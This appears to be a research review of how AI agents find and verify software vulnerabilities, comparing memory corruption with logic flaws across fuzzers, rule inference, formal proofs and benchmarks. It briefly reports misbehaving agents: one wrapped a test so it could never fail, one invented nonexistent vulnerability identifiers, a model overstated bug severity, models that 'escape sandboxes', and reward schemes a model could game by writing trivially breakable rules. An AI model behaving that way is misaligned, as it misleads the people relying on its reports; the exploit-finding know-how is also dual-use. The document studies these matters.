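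If 90.8% of the reviewed candidates are real but only half of the unreviewed ones are, about 53% of the whole set is real. Published evidence neither supports nor rules out that possibility. Candidates that came with a sanitizer report would presumably be confirmed more often than those that came with only an explanation, but the totals combine all types of bugs, so the size of that difference cannot be calculated from them.

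Severity is harder to verify because no crash confirms it. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. In the larger May sample, 493 of the 1,587 real bugs (31%) turned out to be below high severity. Echo reviewed 27 published findings with official identifiers and found that the model had overstated the severity of 13, including seven of the eight it had rated "critical", and understated one.

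One of the downgraded bugs was in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Mythos Preview rated it critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The contractors' ratings may have matched the model's so often because both were based on much the same material, while maintainers know how people run their software. Rating a memory bug therefore requires knowing how the program is used, which judging a logic flaw requires from the start.

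### Two tools with the same signal

If the crash signal accounted for most of the success on memory corruption, tools that use the same signal should find much the same bugs. Google runs two such tools on V8. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs and watches for crashes. BigSleep is an AI agent that grew out of Naptime. Its first real-world find was a memory error in the database engine SQLite (Project Zero, 2024). Both tools look for bugs in newly added code and report them through ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files them in Chrome's public issue tracker.

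*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the bugs that Fuzzilli and BigSleep reported from April to September 2026. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a code change within hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a proof of concept for each bug it finds.

| April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
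| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

The tool that does better changes from row to row, so the definitions matter. Not every report is useful, even when the crash signal has almost no false alarms. Many of BigSleep's early reports concerned faults in V8's configuration, which were genuine but had little effect on security. Many of Fuzzilli's were duplicates, because one bug can crash a program in slightly different places and ClusterFuzz may count each as new. Groß calls a vulnerability actionable if developers did not mark it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and made at least one code change in response. By that definition, 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 47% of BigSleep's were actionable.

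The two tools found largely different vulnerabilities, with an overlap of 25% in the issue tracker. Groß thinks this method tends to underestimate overlap, so he also tested whether each tool could in theory have found vulnerabilities reported since 2023. In those experiments, the overlap was roughly 60%. Even then, only one of the tools could have found a substantial share of the vulnerabilities, and he recommends that software makers use both. He does not compare costs, because nobody has tuned BigSleep for efficiency.

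With the signal held constant, the difference must come from how each tool generates candidates and how much computing it gets. For at least one fuzzer, more computing made no difference. *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, describes tests of Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, on 54 known vulnerabilities. Jazzer exploited 8 of them whether it ran on 3 processor cores for 12 hours or on 50 cores for 24 hours, 33 times as much computing. On half of the programs, it took no more than 15 minutes to reach 95% of the code it would ever reach. The other flaws needed inputs with a precise structure, such as a valid archive with particular contents, and random changes almost never produce one.

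More spending therefore buys more confirmed bugs only while the agent still has new ideas to test. The agent can tell from the crash signal whether an idea worked, but it may not be able to tell how close a failed idea came. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes an example in the colour-management library Little CMS. The library checks that a picture's colour format matches the expected one, but a special "any format" value skips part of the check. A malicious file can then claim 13 colour channels where the library expects one. A sanitizer can report an error only much later, when another part of the program reads 13 values from a space meant for one ordinary pixel.

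A fuzzer that happened to create the mismatch would get no sign that the input was useful and would probably drop it. An AI agent that only reads the code is likely to accept the check as sound. Most of the search for this memory bug is as unguided as a search for a logic flaw, and reaching the point where the crash can help requires understanding the program.

Memory bugs are rare in important software partly because they were easy to confirm, and fuzzers have spent years finding the easily reached crashes. Nobody has searched as thoroughly for logic flaws, so more of them may be left. Suppose 100 of 1,000 logic-flaw candidates are real instead of 20, and the only available check has a 10% false-alarm rate. It would pass 90 real flaws and 90 false ones. At the invented prices used earlier, each real flaw would cost $211, not far above the $156 for a memory bug with a perfect check.

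## Building a signal for logic flaws

The search calculation treats the method of checking for a bug as fixed. But a written rule can make a logic flaw easy to confirm, as it did for Graylog's access tokens. If a model could write such rules itself, it could build its own signal, and the gap in verifiability between the two kinds of bug might close as models improve.

### From a rule to a verdict

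To build a check for the mug shop, an agent first infers a rule. It might read the checkout code, see a field called "amount due" and guess that an order's total is never negative. Next it turns the rule into runnable code, such as a line that stops the program when a total falls below zero. Then it searches for an order that breaks the rule, and soon tries one for −3 mugs. Finally it has to decide whether the violation comes from a flaw in the shop or a mistake in the rule, because the same search will also turn up a legitimate refund for three returned mugs.

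The first three steps produce things that a machine can run or inspect, but the last one depends on what the designers wanted. A rule inferred by an agent adds a third answer to the two that Liu and colleagues compare, which are the designers' intention and what the code does. The useful cases are those in which the code allows a request:

| Designers' intention | Inferred rule | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
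| Deny | Deny | Allow | The check reports a real flaw |
| Allow | Deny | Allow | The check raises a false alarm |
| Deny | Allow | Allow | The check misses a flaw |
| Allow | Allow | Allow | Nothing is wrong |

A machine can read the second and third columns but not the first, so it cannot tell a real flaw from a false alarm, or a missed flaw from correct behaviour. If the agent copies its rule from the code, the second and third columns always agree and the check never finds anything. A useful rule has to come from somewhere else, such as the documentation, another part of the program or other programs that do the same job.

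False alarms from wrong rules can outnumber real flaws, just as false candidates can in a search. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 rules for a large program and 95% of them are right. The code violates 20 of the correct rules, and each violation reveals a real flaw. The 50 wrong rules are too strict, so ordinary use of the program violates them too. Then 20 of the 70 alarms, or 29%, are real. If 99% of the rules were right, about two thirds of the alarms would be real.

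### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks one example, such as whether two $20 mugs come to $40. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs to find one that breaks it. This is much like fuzzing, except that the tool looks for a broken rule instead of a crash. Programmers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests because good rules are hard to think of.

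In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to read a package's code and documentation, propose rules, and write and run the tests. They instructed it to propose only rules that the code or its documentation explicitly claimed to follow. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the test was at fault before reporting a bug. On 100 popular Python packages, it produced 984 bug reports at a cost of $5,474, or $5.56 each.

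Two of the researchers then reviewed 50 reports drawn at random from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. With only 50 reports, the true share of valid ones could be anywhere from 42% to 70%, and it would probably be lower if the lowest-scoring fifth were included. An invalid report can come from a badly written test as well as from a wrong rule, so 44% is a rough upper estimate of how often the rules behind these reports were wrong.

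Before discussing their disagreements, the two reviewers had a κ of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had accepted half of the reports, they would have given the same verdict on about two in three.

The researchers used their review to write a scoring guide, and the model applied it to every report. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were valid, a much better rate. But if 56% of the top 80% of reports were valid, the full set contained more than 400 valid bugs, and this filter kept about 4% of them.

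The low price per report also excludes the cost of expert review. Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. Adding a hypothetical $100 per report for an expert's time would raise that to about $189 per valid bug.

The most convincing bugs broke rules that came from outside the program. In the numerical library NumPy, the agent tested a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which by definition contains only positive numbers, and found that a rounding problem sometimes made it return negative ones. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud, the agent tested whether a dictionary split into chunks could be put back together, and found that the splitting function kept returning the first chunk. The maintainers accepted fixes for both. Neither bug caused a crash, and the agent found them without a second implementation to compare against.

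The failures came from rules that sounded right but were wrong. The agent tested whether a date library's Easter function always returns a Sunday, and for some years in the old Julian calendar it does not. The maintainers said this was intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ. In *requests*, a library for fetching web pages, the agent found a type with "Dict" in its name that did not behave like a Python dictionary. Someone had raised the same point in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the type was never meant to. The agent had internet access and could have found this reply.

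In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which rule is correct. They also describe a test that initially missed a bug. It passed because the agent had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed the bug. Unlike a false alarm, a test that cannot fail gives a reviewer nothing to look at.

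Property-based testing can detect some wrong numerical output without a second program for comparison, and it can check business rules that are clear from names and documentation. The study looked for bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, so it provides little evidence of how often an agent would correctly infer a rule about permissions.

### Rules inferred for security

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that infers security rules specifically. An agent first writes a threat model, which records what an attacker controls and which parts of the program's state matter. It then reads the code piece by piece and tries to demonstrate any bug it suspects. When it judges a piece of code safe, it must write the assumption behind that judgment as an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the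 assertion.

An assertion makes a violation of an application-specific rule as easy to detect as a crash. It can also guide a fuzzer's search. If the rule is that a length stays below a maximum, the fuzzer can measure how far each input is from breaking it and keep the inputs that come closer than earlier ones.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with the Little CMS bug. An ordinary fuzzer gets no signal when it creates a mismatch between the two colour channel counts, but an assertion that the counts must be equal gives it one as soon as they differ.

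The researchers compared Code-Augur with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 39 known vulnerabilities from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Code-Augur reproduced 33 of the vulnerabilities and Claude Code reproduced 32. Code-Augur also found 26 bugs that were not on the list, while Claude Code found 12. Broken assertions led directly to 21 of Code-Augur's 59 finds. A bug counted only if an input reproduced it, which favours bugs that cause crashes, so the comparison mostly shows that written rules help in the search for memory corruption too.

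The tool turned up logic flaws when the researchers stopped requiring a crash and ran it on well-tested open-source projects. It found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. Going by the published descriptions, about ten, including ways to bypass access lists and filters, are not memory errors. The tool made access-control and business-logic flaws easier to find, but no sanitizer could confirm them, so the researchers read each report, traced the problem through the code and judged whether it violated the developers' intent.

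A bug in gpsd, a program that reads GPS receivers, shows how hard it can be to automate that verdict. The program stored satellite data in an array with 184 places. The agent inferred that the number of visible satellites should never exceed 184, but many of the program's drivers copied the number straight from incoming messages, so a malformed message could set it higher. The fuzzer violated this rule, and the violation revealed a real bug.

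Luo and colleagues then followed the rule through the project's later history. The developers' first repair limited the number in only one of the functions that used it. That could have stopped a sanitizer from reporting an error, but it left the rule broken, because other functions still received the excessive number. Over the next four months, the developers also added limits in the drivers. Another input then broke the rule, this time with a legitimate number. One make of receiver reports up to 230 satellites, so the developers enlarged the array to 230.

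The machine registered both violations as a count above 184, but the first came from an error in the code and the second from an error in the rule's bound. A fact about a piece of hardware distinguished the two cases.

When an assertion is violated, Code-Augur has a language model reproduce the violation, inspect the program's state and decide whether the inferred rule was mistaken. But Code-Augur uses a fuzzer to attack the assertions partly because a second language model would share the blind spots of the first. That objection applies equally to a model judging its own rule. Code-Augur does not report how often the inferred rules were wrong.

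The agent could infer the gpsd rule because one part of the program had room for 184 satellites and another accepted any number. A program that is consistently wrong has no such conflict. If nothing in the mug shop's code conflicts with a negative quantity, an agent that reads only the code may conclude that quantities can be any whole number.

LogicScan, a tool for smart contracts, gets around this by learning its rules from popular contracts. If nearly every well-used lending contract checks a borrower's collateral before releasing money, a new one without that check is suspicious, even if its own code is consistent. Because the rules come from outside the code under test, they can catch flaws that aren't visible in that code alone. But a contract may leave out a common check for a good reason, and popular contracts may share a mistake. Someone also has to decide which contracts to learn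 from. The approach suits smart contracts because many of them do the same few jobs and publish their code, while most online shops keep theirs private.

### Translating a design into logic

*Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) describes LL-Verifier, a tool that looks for design flaws. Language models translate a plain-text description of how a system should work into formal logic. A conventional program called a model checker then explores every sequence of events that the description permits.

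Suppose the owner of a smart plug can invite a guest and later remove them. The guest can switch on the plug through the manufacturer's server or by sending a command directly over the home network. The rule is that only the owner and current guests may control the plug. The four possible events form only 64 three-step sequences, and the model checker tries them all. It finds that if the owner invites the guest and then removes them, the guest's direct command may still work, because the server has deleted the guest but the plug still accepts the old key. Several real products had this kind of flaw.

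The researchers applied LL-Verifier to 27 smart-home devices and found 35 logic flaws, 30 of them previously unknown. They confirmed all 30 on real devices, and 14 manufacturers have acknowledged the problems. Once a model exists, checking it takes under half a second.

Fang and colleagues argue that the tool gives no false positives within its defined scope, since any sequence of events that meets the formal definition of a violation is a violation. But this guarantee covers only the formal model, which can misrepresent the device. Manufacturers sometimes depart from their own designs, so the tests on real devices matter. The method also cannot find a flaw that a programmer introduced while implementing a sound design.

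People provide the description, check that each of its rules states an event and a consequence, specify whom to trust, and choose the security goals. LL-Verifier supports only two goals, which are to prevent attackers from taking over a device remotely and from controlling it without permission. It therefore does not infer what the designers wanted. It makes access-control and design flaws checkable where the goal is general enough to hold for nearly every smart-home device.

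Even so, the language models had the most trouble with the goals. On a benchmark of 29 system descriptions averaging 425 words, they translated 96.8% of the rules about how a system works but only 64.3% of the properties it should satisfy. Without human help, the resulting models could reveal 65.5% of the flaws. The rest, including all five descriptions with flaws known from earlier research, needed an average of 2.3 manual corrections.

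### Machine-checked proof

Testing can show that a rule fails, but rarely that it always holds. There are about 10⁴⁸ different 20-byte captions, too many to run through the photo program. A formal proof covers all of them by reasoning. If the repaired program stops copying after 16 bytes, every position it writes to is inside the buffer, whatever the caption contains.

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. This gives an AI agent a verifiable signal for a new kind of task. The agent can write many invalid proofs without making an accepted proof less trustworthy, because the proof assistant rejects the invalid ones.

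Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. The researchers had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They write that proving software correct has historically required years of expert effort. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for continuously fuzzing open-source software, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

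According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report on the project, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions, and an independent proof assistant called Rocq checked the proofs. The proofs total 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 for each entry point, which no person could review.

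Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Another depended on the order in which a program used its open files. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the fixed versions correct.

Most of this concerns crashes, so it strengthens the signal for the type of bug that already had the best one. Unlike a sanitizer, a proof rules out crashes for every input it covers. РБК-Украина also lists one logic error among the bugs found, a way to bypass a restriction on loading files. This suggests the method can find logic flaws, at least when existing tests or code provide a rule to prove.

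A proof assistant can verify that code obeys a stated rule, but not that the rule is the right one. Suppose someone proves that the mug shop's total always equals the price times the quantity. An order of −3 mugs at $20 comes to −$60, which obeys the rule, so the flawed shop passes. It also passes if the rule is that the total is positive whenever the quantity is positive, because that rule doesn't cover negative quantities. A rule that no total is ever negative would catch the flaw, but the repaired shop would also fail if it records refunds as negative orders.

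Assumptions about the computer also limit a proof. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that are compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and do one thing at a time in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They do not cover the same library when it shares memory with other tasks running at the same time. Anthropic cautions that verified software is not free of errors.

Models are fairly good at writing a specification when someone describes the task. The website ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 test in which Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. Only 81.3% passed the benchmark's own scoring, which is based on matching a reference version. Part of the difference may come from reasonable specifications that differ from the reference, so human and automatic judgements of the right rule can differ even when the task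 is described. An agent looking for logic flaws has a harder job because it must also work out the task description.

### Teaching a model to infer rules

Better models seem to write better rules. When Luo and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on a second benchmark, the number of bugs found through broken assertions fell from 24 to 13, while the numbers from other methods barely changed. They reported that DeepSeek struggled to stay focused on setting and refining rules over a long task. Maaz and colleagues noticed that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were better than Sonnet 4 at reconsidering their own tests. If this trend continues, models' checks for logic flaws will improve along with their other skills, which fits a constant lag better than a lasting limit.

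The improvement may be uneven across logic flaws, though. A better agent could look up how many satellites a receiver can report, because that is in the manufacturer's documents. But only a shop's owner may know whether customers are allowed to combine two discount codes, and a smarter model can't look up a rule that nobody wrote down. An agent working for the owner can ask, but an attacker's agent usually can't. The attacker may not care, however, whether the owner would call the loss a bug.

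Labs could also try to train this skill directly, but a model should not earn rewards simply for using its own rules. If it earned points whenever the shop's code broke a rule it had written, it would learn to write rules that are easy to break, such as a ban on refunds. If it earned points for proving its rules, it would learn to prove trivial ones, such as that every total is a number.

Patches offer a way around this, as they do when a lab trains a model to attack known flaws. A lab could reward the model for proposing a rule only if the vulnerable version of a program violates it and the patched version satisfies it when processing the same orders. For Shopizer, the rule that every quantity is at least 1 would pass, because the patch enforces it. In a shop that records refunds as negative orders, a rule against negative totals would earn no reward, since refunds would violate it in both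 versions. The model would practise inferring the right rule, and its answers would be checked automatically.

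## Test results with and without a crash signal

The argument's fourth premise is that skill gained on confirmable bugs carries over only partly to other bugs. If so, each new generation of models should improve more on memory corruption than on logic flaws. Researchers have tested successive models on fixed sets of bugs, some with a crash signal and some without, and the most useful comparison is how fast scores rose in each group.

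### Exploiting known bugs in Firefox

The largest jump between two models was in a Firefox test, where Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic took 50 known vulnerabilities in SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and gave each model five attempts at each one, or 250 trials. Every trial began with an input that crashed the engine, and the model had to turn that crash into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choosing.

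Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials (72.4%), and Opus 4.6 succeeded in under 1% of its trials. Mythos Preview's successes cover at least 37 of the 50 bugs, because each bug could count at most five times. In 29 further trials, Mythos Preview gained partial control of the registers, which hold the values a processor is working on.

Anthropic removed the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections for the test, so these exploits would not have worked against an ordinary copy of Firefox. The company also designed and ran the test itself, and nobody has independently replicated it. The often-quoted 90-fold improvement is uncertain too, because Opus 4.6, the baseline, succeeded only twice. Its true success rate could have been from about 0.1% to 3%, which would make the improvement from 25-fold to several hundred-fold.

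The jump is smaller on a broader benchmark. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 repaired vulnerabilities in open-source programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the bug and has two hours to run code where it should not be able to. It proves success by retrieving a secret that changes from run to run. Opus 4.6 did this with the intended bug on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157, a tenfold rise. If any bug counts, the totals are 36 and 226, about a sixfold rise. Mythos Preview was also the only one of these models to reach code execution on the V8 ladder.

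All of these tests start from a known bug, so they measure how well AI can exploit bugs. In the mug shop, nearly all of the difficulty is in noticing that the shop accepts negative quantities. After that, the attacker only has to order −3 mugs. A comparison with logic flaws should therefore use tests of finding memory bugs.

### Finding crashes in open-source projects

Anthropic's five-tier crash ladder comes closer to that. The model gets one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and it isn't given a bug to start from.

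Carlini and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the first tier between 150 and 175 times and the second about 100 times, for a total of 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers. Mythos Preview caused 595, about 2.3 times as many, compared with a 90-fold increase on Firefox between the same two generations. The most striking gains were at the top of the scale, which the older models never reached.

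Even with a nearly perfect crash signal, the ability to find memory bugs only slightly more than doubled, while the ability to exploit them went from almost nothing to routine. Some of the difference may come from the targets. OSS-Fuzz has been fuzzing these projects for years, and any model scores zero on an entry point with no bug behind it. Mythos Preview's 595 crashes come from about 8.5% of the entry points, but nobody knows what share a perfect bug hunter would reach. It could be 10% or 50%.

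### Twenty-one past logic flaws

For logic flaws, the closest equivalent is Anthropic's study of bugs that its researchers already knew about. It covers 21 flaws disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine are in the database engine SQLite, eight in the PNG library image-png, and four in compression tools (three in zstd and one in Brotli).

The model received the unpatched source code but not the patch. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the grader checked whether any of them gave different results on the patched and unpatched versions. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted a bug once even if several runs found it.

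An input can produce a difference by luck, but the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule. The results suggest that luck played little part. One of the four methods, a fuzzer aided by a model, found nothing when the model had to work out the rule itself. If 1,000 inputs were likely to trigger these bugs by chance, the fuzzer should have triggered some of them.

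The other methods rely more on reasoning. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms a suspicion and tests it, as in the search of the photo program. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show step by step, without a proof assistant to check the argument, that the code always follows a rule. A step that fails points to a bug. In symbolic execution, the model directs an engine that treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would lead the program into a chosen state.

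The researchers ran each method in two settings. In the blind setting, the model got only the source code. In the informed setting, it also got the invariant that the bug breaks. Help Net Security gives these results for Mythos 5:

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
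| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13 found by reading, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

The two methods built on traditional bug-hunting tools did worst, and in the symbolic execution runs the model found most of the bugs by reading the code before the engine contributed anything. Anthropic concludes that the simplest methods worked best. The opposite happened with memory corruption, where fuzzers that did no reasoning about the code found thousands of bugs because any crash counted as a finding. The result also seems at odds with Code-Augur, where a fuzzer that tried to break inferred rules led to a good share of the finds. The difference may be that Code-Augur's rules were mostly narrow conditions at a single point in the code, which a fuzzer can approach step by step.

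### What the missing rule costs

In code review, Mythos 5 found 11 bugs without the rule and 20 after learning it, although the grader gave it no feedback during the run in either setting. Once it had the rule, the model could make its own signal for nearly every bug in the set.

A model looking for memory corruption is always in something like the informed setting, because it already knows the rule against writing outside a buffer, which is the same everywhere. Logic flaws lack such a universal rule. The researchers name "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as the continuing challenge, and the figures support this. Building an input that breaks a known rule is no longer much of an obstacle for logic flaws.

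The gap of nine bugs probably overstates how often the model could not work out the rule, though, because telling a model which rule is broken also tells it where to look. SQLite has to keep many rules, and a model might be able to state the right one if asked but spend its run checking others. Suppose it could list 1,000 correct rules and had time to test 100 of them. It would miss nine bugs in ten even though it could state the rules they broke. More runs would steadily find the rest, but they would not help if the model could not state the rule at all.

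The study has some evidence that attention accounts for part of the gap. During the benchmark runs, the models found 316 distinct bugs besides the 21 targets. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model judged whether these findings were real, so the count is less solid than the benchmark scores. Even so, models that missed the target bug often found others, for which the grader gave no credit. A cleaner experiment would give the model a list of 100 true invariants that includes the broken one. If the model still found about 20 bugs, the obstacle would be thinking of the invariant. If it fell back towards 11, the obstacle would be choosing among invariants.

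### The climb from 1 to 15

Anthropic ran blind code review on nine models. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, found 1 bug, Opus 4.5, released two months later, found 5, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) dates that model to November 2026 and reports Anthropic's claim that it is better at discovering vulnerabilities. The test supports this claim, since Mythos 5 found 11 bugs by the same method. If Mythos 5.2 would also find about 20 when told the rules, it has closed nearly half the gap between Mythos 5's blind and informed scores.

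Some of the increase could be recall, because a model trained after a bug became public may already know about it. Tests of memory corruption bugs have the same problem. In earlier work, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could reproduce a high percentage of Firefox's old vulnerabilities. It could not rule out that some of them were in the training data, so it moved on to testing the current version of Firefox.

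The researchers asked each model about all 21 logic flaws without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but this is weak evidence that it remembered them, because it claimed to recall made-up bugs about as often. Opus 5 and the models after it each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024 and at most one of the 11 disclosed later.

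No model recognised the remaining nine bugs, which must all date from after 2024, since at least one model recalled every older one. Subtracting the scores on these nine from the totals gives the scores on the other 12:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bugs that some model recognised | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 bugs that no model recognised | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 did better on the recognised bugs than on the others, 83% against 56%. Opus 4.5 also did better on them, 33% against 11%, although it remembered none. The older bugs may therefore be easier. If so, memory added less to the Mythos score than the difference between the rows suggests.

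The check can miss memorised fixes, because a model may have read SQLite's repaired source code during training without reading a description of the bug. It could then notice that the unpatched code looks wrong in one place but be unable to name the bug when asked. Chance also matters a good deal, because there were only five finds on unrecognised bugs. If a model's true success rate on such bugs were 25%, it would find five or more of nine about one time in 20. The data support the direction of the trend fairly well but leave its slope uncertain.

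The choice of programs limits what we can conclude from the climb. Compression tools, an image library and a database engine have published formats or well-known rules. A file should be unchanged after it is compressed and decompressed, and a model can apply this rule to any compression program, just as it can apply the rule that no program should write outside a buffer. The logic flaws in these tests break rules that a capable reader can look up or work out. The mug shop's policy on discount codes can't be found that way, so testing for violations of it takes a different benchmark.

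### Business rules under false names

Every vulnerability in AnonVul, the benchmark that includes the Graylog flaw, breaks a rule specific to one application. Yang and colleagues started with 154 business-logic vulnerabilities made public between January 2025 and March 2026. They dropped seven that needed proprietary software and 15 with too little public evidence, leaving 132 across nine programming-language families.

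For each flaw, the researchers wrote a specification based on the public advisory, the patch and the code. It states the conditions the attack requires, what counts as a violation and what the repaired program does instead. Human reviewers checked every specification against these sources. An agent with access to the specification and sources then built a working attack. The researchers kept this attack as a reference and replayed it with different invented users to check that the result did not depend on one account name.

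The specification also states what the hidden check should monitor. Some checks compare the application's stored data before and after the attempt. For the mug shop, such a check would save the list of orders and later look for a new one with a negative total that is not a return. Other checks look for protected content in a reply to someone who should not receive it, or use a listener to record an event outside the program. The checks send no requests of their own, so an agent can't detect them from odd traffic. The researchers tested each check on the faulty and repaired versions, as they did with the Graylog check.

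Finally, the researchers removed everything that would identify the software, including product names, version numbers, and recognizable combinations of web addresses and ports. They kept the roles, permissions and workflows because the agent has to reason about them. For Graylog, hiding the name cut the discovery rate by 40%.

Six AI agents attempted every flaw twice. In the black-box setting, they could use only the running application, and in the grey-box setting, they could also read its source code. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes and $5.

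| Agent's model | Running application only | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |

The best score, 23.11%, is low for flaws that an agent can demonstrate in a running program. But the six agents together solved 63 of the 132 flaws (48%) at least once. With the source code and one attempt each, they solved 58 together, compared with 35 for Opus 4.8, the best model. However, only the hidden check shows which attempts succeeded, so someone searching a real application this way would have to sort 12 attempts per flaw by hand or trust the agents' own reports.

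AnonVul provides little evidence about growth. Opus 4.8 solved 61 of its 264 attempts and Sonnet 4.6 solved 49. With one attempt per setting, chance could easily produce that difference. The test also gives no credit for finding flaws other than the target. On Gitea, a program for hosting source code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but scored zero, because the target flaw broke a rule that collaborators with read-only access must not see unpublished releases.

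### What the name is worth

To measure how much the disguise mattered, the researchers restored the names and versions for 20 of the flaws, without revealing the advisory. Success rose from 21.25% (51 of 240 attempts) to 40.83% (98 of 240). On one program, a file server called Copyparty, it rose from 2 of 12 attempts to 12 of 12. Even without Copyparty, success rose from about 21% to 38%.

In 31.3% of the attempts with names restored, the agent explicitly used prior knowledge of the software, and in 24.2% it mentioned known or suspected vulnerabilities. Knowing the name sometimes hurt performance, as when Kimi K2.6 recognised Gitea and spent its run on old vulnerabilities unrelated to the target.

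Yang and colleagues treat the lower figure as the more faithful measure of discovery, and it is when the question is whether a model can work out an unfamiliar program's rules. But an agent that knows a program's name may remember its rules as well as its old bugs. It may remember, for example, what a collaborator on Gitea is supposed to be able to do, which a human expert would legitimately use. An attacker who targets a well-known open-source program knows its name, so the higher figure is the better guide there. The lower figure is closer for a company's private ordering system, which no model has read about.

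The effect of names also fits the suspicion that models do better on memory corruption partly because their training data contains more about it. That data probably includes Gitea's documentation but nothing about the mug shop.

### More time, and a model that never ran

Heelan's exploit-writing agents kept solving harder problems as he spent more tokens. Yang and colleagues tested whether the same was true for logic flaws. They took ten flaws that none of the six agents had solved, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 per attempt, and added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

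Of 160 planned attempts, eight succeeded, on three of the ten flaws. Five of the eight finished within the old limits of 20 minutes and $5, so the larger budget can explain at most three of the successes. The other five came from a newer model or a luckier run. In one failed attempt on Grav, a system for managing websites, GPT-5.6 Sol used its full hour and $27.62 testing ideas about password resets, sessions and two-factor logins, none of which was the flaw. Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls against XWiki, a wiki program, and began inventing identifiers for vulnerabilities that do not exist.

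The ten flaws were chosen as the hardest available, so this result doesn't show that spending money is useless for finding ordinary logic flaws. It shows what spending achieves when agents get no partial signal. An agent with the wrong idea about a memory bug also gets no crash, but it knows to look for one. These agents didn't know which of many possible rules to test, and they could spend an hour thoroughly testing the wrong ones.

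OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, and one by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore has no score, and 23.11% is not necessarily the limit of what AI could do with business logic in 2026. Sol succeeded in four of its 20 attempts at flaws that all six earlier agents had failed to solve, the best result in that round.

Yang and colleagues read all 1,353 failed attempts from the main test and sorted them by what went wrong:

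| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Did not work out who should be denied what | 34.59% |
| Lost control of the test, for example by looping or losing a needed account | 24.24% |
| Pursued the wrong target or misunderstood the interface | 22.25% |
| Misjudged the result | 14.41% |
| Overlooked decisive evidence it had already seen | 4.51% |

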